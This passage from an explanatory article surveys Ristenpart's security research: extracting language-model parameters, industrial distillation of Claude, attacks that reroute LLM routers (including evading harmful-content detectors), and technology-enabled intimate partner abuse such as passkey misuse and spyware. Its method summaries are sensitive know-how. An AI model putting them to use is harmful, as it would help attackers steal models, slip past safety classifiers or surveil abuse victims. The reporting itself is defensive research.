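A chatbot's model is far larger than anything in the 2016 experiments, and no one can solve for its parameters in the same way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explained why methods for copying whole neural networks did not scale. Those methods rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impractical with text. They also can't handle several standard components of language models, and they need more precise answers than companies provide.

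Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr, tried to copy only the last layer. To choose the next word or piece of a word, a language model first computes an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The last layer turns this list into a score for every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores cannot vary freely. If the list had only two numbers, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, and an attacker who collected enough answers could find that there were only two. The number of patterns gives the length of the list, known as the model's width, and the patterns give the last layer, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine from the scores.

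The researchers recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the method worked, and the team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack was the first to extract precise parameters from a commercial language model through its interface, but those parameters were a small part of each model and not enough to run a chatbot.

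### Large-scale copying of behaviour

A competitor can benefit from a model's answers without having its parameters. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copying a model to match its output on every input and copying it only to do well at the same tasks. Unauthorised distillation has the second aim. The copier collects the original's answers and trains a different model on them. The new model may pick up the original's skill at programming, for example, despite having a different design, parameters and weaknesses.

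In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. Google and OpenAI also reported coordinated copying that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

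Anthropic first attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic put the Alibaba figure for May to July at 151 million and accused seven Chinese labs in all. The two counts can't be added together because their periods overlap. Anthropic also said that some labs had sent their own users' conversations to Claude to collect its replies, and that these included sensitive information about individuals and companies. This privacy harm is very different from model inversion because the exposed people were customers of the company doing the copying.

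Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the general accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six companies and described copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the number of exchanges cannot show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Some of the advisory's details also look unreliable. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models copied.

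Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusations in a long dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and stolen payment details is fraud on any view, but a company's rights over the answers it sells are less clear.

### Ristenpart on protecting today's models

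When the 2016 paper won its award in 2026, Ristenpart told the University of Toronto that the more an interface reveals about how a model reached a prediction, the more a malicious user can learn from each query. He said the same issue now affects how large AI companies "design the chat interfaces for modern proprietary generative AI". He added that these interfaces remain hard to secure, and that researchers and companies are still looking for a balance between offering useful functions and keeping parameters confidential.

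Recent defences at Anthropic illustrate the trade-off, although they protect the model's behaviour more than its parameters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and the figure refers to how much reasoning text is extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure probably excludes copying that the company has failed to detect. The detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) noted that a legitimate customer can have a request blocked and still be charged for it.

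The US agencies instead recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This has a drawback too, since a customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Misdirecting an LLM router

Ristenpart has also studied how users can undermine the pricing of services built on large language models (LLMs). Many applications use an LLM router, a program that scores how hard each query looks and sends it to an expensive model if the score passes a threshold, or to a cheaper one if it doesn't. The developer sets the threshold to control costs, for instance so that no more than a fifth of ordinary queries go to the expensive model.

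*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), which Ristenpart co-wrote, showed that users can alter their queries so that the router sends them to the expensive model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, including ones whose workings the attacker did not know, and it did not make the answers worse. A user might do this to get the best model at the price of a cheaper service, or to run up the developer's bill.

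The paper calls the robustness of such systems "a distinct problem in AI safety". Most research on manipulated inputs concerns a model's output, whereas here the attacker wants to control which model responds. The experiments dealt with cost and quality, which are modest stakes for a safety problem. But Shafran and colleagues pointed out that a service might also use several specialised models to detect different kinds of harmful content, and that a user who steered a query away from the right one might avoid detection. They left that possibility for later work.

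Filtering out odd-looking queries was a poor defence because the attackers could make the altered queries look normal. Shafran and colleagues suggested watching for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. A later study, *RerouteGuard* (2026), tested three attack methods on four widely used routers and found an average success rate above 80 percent. Its proposed detector caught almost all of the attacks and wrongly flagged, on average, fewer than 4 percent of normal queries, though that could still mean many false alarms in a busy application.

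## Technology-enabled abuse by intimate partners

Ristenpart studies technology-enabled abuse, in which people use phones, accounts, apps or devices to monitor, harass or control someone, usually a current or former partner. Most of these abusers use only functions that a system already offers, as did the customers who copied models in the 2016 study, and they seldom need technical skill. What they learn can help them find and attack the victim in person.

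Companies design most account security to stop a stranger who connects from somewhere else. According to CITP's *How Tech is Failing Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, Ristenpart explained in a talk at Princeton University why this doesn't work against an abusive partner. The partner can often guess the victim's password or force the victim to reveal it, may live in the same home, and may own the device or pay for the account. If the partner logs in with the right password from the victim's own computer, the login looks legitimate.

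### A shared family account

The Clinic to End Tech Abuse, which Ristenpart co-founded in New York, encountered this problem with its first client. An abuser could see the client's photos, probably through iCloud Family Sharing, an Apple feature that links the accounts of people in a household. If so, there was no break-in, and a scan for malicious software would have found nothing. A new phone connected to the same accounts might have kept sharing the photos.

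Family phone plans cause similar problems. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that the account holder often receives detailed information about the other person's calls, texts and voicemails. One survivor's phone was in her husband's name, and the phone company refused to change that. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2023 that the account holder can typically also track the phones' locations, a feature meant to protect children, and that some abusers cut off a partner's service for a few days as punishment.

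The Safe Connections Act of 2022, a US law, entitles survivors to take their phones off a plan they share with an abuser. But IAPP noted that if the phone company contacts the account holder about the request, the abuser may learn that the victim is preparing to leave and respond with violence. Some abusers also stay connected to victims through children. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser had given a child a device. The other parent may not be allowed to take the device away if the abuser has a legal right to contact the child.

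### What survivors and professionals described

Freed and colleagues, including Ristenpart, worked with New York City's Family Justice Centers, which offer survivors legal help, counselling and other services. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors, all women aged 18 to 65, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Only one survivor still lived with her abuser, so the study provides less evidence about people in that situation.

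Freed and colleagues sorted the abuse into four kinds. In the first, the abuser owns the victim's device or account, or pays for it. In the second, the abuser gets into a device or account that belongs to the victim. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared a password as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Twenty-six described abusers who got into accounts remotely, typically by guessing a password or answering the security questions. The third kind is harassment by message or post, and the fourth is exposing private information, such as intimate images. The participants included both survivors and professionals who had each seen many clients, so these counts don't measure how common each problem is.

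Most of the abusers were "UI-bound", the paper's term for attackers who have logged in successfully and use only the normal user interface (UI). Several used security features against the victim. After taking over an account, an abuser could turn on two-factor authentication, which sends a login code to a phone, and register his own number. The victim then needed a code sent to the abuser to recover the account. Another abuser used permanent deletion, which many people regard as good for privacy. He forced a survivor to give him her password and deleted the journal in which she had recorded the abuse.

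Common safety advice often doesn't fit these circumstances. Professionals told survivors to buy a new phone, but many survivors depended on the abuser for money. Others needed social media to stay in touch with friends and family, or had to communicate with the abuser about their children. Some put up with harassment because they feared that reporting or blocking it would make the abuser more violent.

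### Spyware and dual-use apps

Fifteen participants in the interview study suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a device, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases, and nobody could name a product. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, again including Ristenpart, investigated what spyware an abuser could easily find. They began with searches such as "track my girlfriend", used the search engine's suggestions to find more searches, and collected about 27,000 web addresses.

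CITP reported that about 60 of a random sample of 100 of those addresses related to spying on a partner. They included how-to blogs, question-and-answer forums and links to apps. Of the thousand apps the team then examined, about 28 percent were potential tools for such spying. Some developers advertised this use openly. Other apps were dual-use, meaning they have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or supervising a child, but an abuser can also use them to spy.

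The researchers also posed as an abuser and emailed customer support for 11 apps. Of the nine that replied, eight went along with the plan and gave advice on hiding the app, and only one warned that it might be illegal.

Anti-spyware tools caught most of the apps sold outside the official app stores but did poorly on those inside them. This is partly because it is hard to decide what to flag, since the same location-sharing app may be welcome on one phone and dangerous on another. Removing an app can also alert the person who installed it. Freed and colleagues therefore suggested tools that would let a victim send the abuser selected harmless data instead of stopping the data altogether.

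### How a clinic consultation works

CITP reported that the researchers found no technologists among the services supporting survivors in New York. Many professionals at these services searched the web when a client had a technical problem. Better products might eventually help, but Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) argued in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* that victims also needed personal help now. They designed a consultation with a trained technologist and revised it after 14 focus groups with 56 professionals.

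A caseworker first refers the client, who brings in any devices that need checking. The consultant asks about the client's main worries and then works through three stages:

1. Understand. The consultant uses a questionnaire to check for common risks, such as passwords the abuser could guess or children who take devices on visits. The consultant also draws a "technograph", a map of the client's devices, accounts and family members, which can reveal indirect routes such as a child's tablet that receives the client's login codes.
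2. Investigate. A program called ISDi lists the apps on a phone and highlights risky ones. The consultant then goes through account settings by hand with the client, looking for unfamiliar logins, shared locations and backups that someone else can read.
3. Advise. The consultant explains what might be happening and what could fix it. Before changing anything, the client makes a safety plan with a professional, ideally one who knows the history of the abuse.

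The third stage may end with the client changing nothing. A paralegal told the researchers that it would sometimes be better to leave spyware in place, since removing it could provoke the abuser. The client may also want to photograph the spyware before removing it, as evidence for a court.

The scan must also not alert the abuser. Havron and colleagues tested ISDi against six sophisticated spyware apps. Five gave the abuser no sign of the scan. The sixth could send the abuser system logs that showed a USB connection, but not what it was for.

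Over six months, the team saw 44 clients and 105 devices. They found security problems for 23 clients, some of whom had more than one:

| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Passwords the abuser knew or could guess | 14 |
| Unknown or abuser-owned devices with access to an account | 12 |
| Phone plan shared with or paid for by the abuser | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
| Tablet with its built-in protections removed | 1 |

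ISDi flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were false alarms and 61 were dual-use apps. Clients recognised all the dual-use apps except a controller for home surveillance cameras, which was the only possible spyware ISDi found. The other two possible cases of spyware were browser extensions that consultants found by checking laptops. There may have been so few cases because most clients had left the abuser and replaced or reset their phones. Abusers who could already read a client's account also had little need for spyware.

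In the earlier interviews, at least seven survivors said that abusers regained access no matter what the survivors did. The account checks help explain how. Three clinic clients kept their passwords in files that their devices copied to a compromised iCloud account, and several had emailed themselves new passwords using accounts the abuser could probably read.

Havron and colleagues usually had a plausible explanation for what the abuser knew, but not proof. They found no problem for 19 clients, many of whom were visibly relieved, and could not explain the experiences of two others. The clients had come because they were worried about technology, so the 52 percent with security problems does not estimate the rate among survivors in general. The study did not follow clients long enough to tell whether the advice kept abusers out.

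### From research project to standing service

The clinic opened in late 2018 and works with the New York City Mayor's Office to End Domestic and Gender-Based Violence. Its original rules kept clients and consultants anonymous to each other, which protected both but made it hard to build trust. Hour-long appointments were often too short to check every device, and returning clients could not ask for the same consultant.

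*Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence* (Tseng, Sabet and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-month study, covering 62 cases, of a new system in which an administrator assigns each client to one volunteer. The volunteer stays with the case and can help by phone, text or email. Each volunteer has a phone number and email address that don't reveal their real name. New volunteers train with experienced consultants and staff of the Family Justice Centers, then sit in on appointments before taking cases alone. Clients can ask for help at any time, but volunteers have to set limits on their availability and work out when it is safe to contact a client.

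At the time of that study the clinic had about 30 consultants. Lana Ramjit, then its director of operations, told IAPP that by 2023 it had one full-time employee, four part-time staff and about a dozen volunteers, and was helping roughly 160 people a year. The clinic had received 550 direct referrals since 2020. According to the newest description, from 2026, it receives referrals for "hundreds" of survivors a year.

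Even so, the clinic is small for a city of more than eight million people. Ramjit said in Forensic Focus' *Lana Ramjit, Director Of Operations, Clinic To End Tech Abuse*, that it turns away survivors from outside its area because it lacks capacity. The clinic has published a toolkit for people who want to start similar clinics. Recruiting more volunteers is complicated because a clinic has to make sure that no abuser signs up as a consultant. The written guides also go out of date whenever a company rearranges its settings.

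Much of the work is routine, such as changing passwords and reviewing login histories. Ramjit defended spending researchers' time on it, saying the experience shows them how to design better services. She also expected AI to extend familiar forms of abuse, with voice imitation used for impersonation and deepfakes for blackmail.

### Testing passkeys for abuse

Better design could help people who never visit a clinic. In 2018 Freed and colleagues proposed that companies review new features from an abuser's point of view before releasing them. For example, an app that shows a user's recent locations on its opening screen may be more useful to an abuser than to the user. Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure and applied it to passkeys in *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (2025).

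A passkey replaces a password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website holds one key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the other secret. At login the website sends a challenge, the device signs it with the secret key, and the website checks the signature. The user typically approves this with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Since the secret key never goes to the website, a fake site cannot trick someone into typing it in. By May 2024, 400 million Google accounts had passkeys enabled.

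The six steps of the analysis, with what the team did at each, are:

1. Define the attacker. The team assumed someone who knows the victim and can either unlock the victim's device or log in once from another one. The attacker wants to read an account, lock the victim out, or make the victim doubt that the account is safe.
2. Explore the product as an ordinary user. The team created, used, copied and deleted passkeys on six services, and found some of the designs confusing even for experts.
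3. List possible ways to cause harm. The team came up with seven.
4. Write a test for each, in which an analyst plays the abuser and the victim in turn.
5. Run the tests. The team used four operating systems and 15 services, and checked whether the victim could notice each attack and undo it.
6. Describe the successful attacks as short scenarios that non-specialists can follow.

Most of the attacks worked. An abuser who could unlock a device could add a fingerprint to it, with no clear notification to the owner, and then use the owner's passkeys whenever the device was within reach. Logging out of accounts did not prevent this. An abuser with a phone and its PIN could also copy the passkeys to another device and log in from there. On CVS, Porkbun and TikTok, the researchers found no way for a victim to detect this access or end it.

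The results show how brief access can become lasting access. Because every attack requires some access to begin with, this isn't evidence that passkeys are less safe than passwords overall. Daffalla and colleagues recommended clearer notifications, account pages that show where passkeys are in use, and this kind of testing before release.

Notifications alone may not be enough. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to investigate test accounts on Google, PayPal and LinkedIn to which an attacker had added a passkey. To secure an account, participants had to remove that passkey, change the password and end the attacker's sessions. Nobody managed all three without help, although every participant had a university degree and seven were consultants at the clinic. Some assumed that a new password would disable the passkey. Google's security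 wizard did not deal with passkeys, and many participants finished it and wrongly thought the account was safe.

### What Ristenpart asks of companies, lawmakers and researchers

Ristenpart ended his Princeton talk by asking companies and computer scientists to pay more attention to the most vulnerable people their work affects, CITP reported. He also urged them to volunteer with organisations that support victims and to develop new protections. In his papers with Freed and Daffalla, he asks more specifically that companies test products for abuse before release.

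Companies can't rely on automatic detection, because abuse may look identical to normal use. A photograph of a gun may be an obvious threat to the person who receives it but mean nothing to a moderator. Practitioners told IAPP they most wanted a direct channel through which vetted specialists could raise individual cases with a platform. Such channels were rare in 2023, and one clinic's co-founder said she had succeeded only when she happened to know someone at the company.

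Ristenpart told the Princeton audience that judges often did not regard digital harassment as grounds for a protection order, although such an order can forbid an abuser to send messages. IAPP described a woman who proved in court that her husband had used technology to abuse her but was refused an order because he had not been physically violent. Ristenpart also said that abusers create fake profiles in a victim's name, sometimes with advertisements inviting strangers to the victim's home. Because the abuser technically owns the account, the victim may struggle to have it taken down, especially by smaller websites.

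Ristenpart has said his group works with lawmakers as well as technology companies, but the talk identified gaps in the law without proposing particular legislation. *Mitigating Technology Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence* (Ristenpart, 2021) presented the clinic to researchers as an example of an "advocate-scientist" model, in which they combine basic research with direct work for the community they study.
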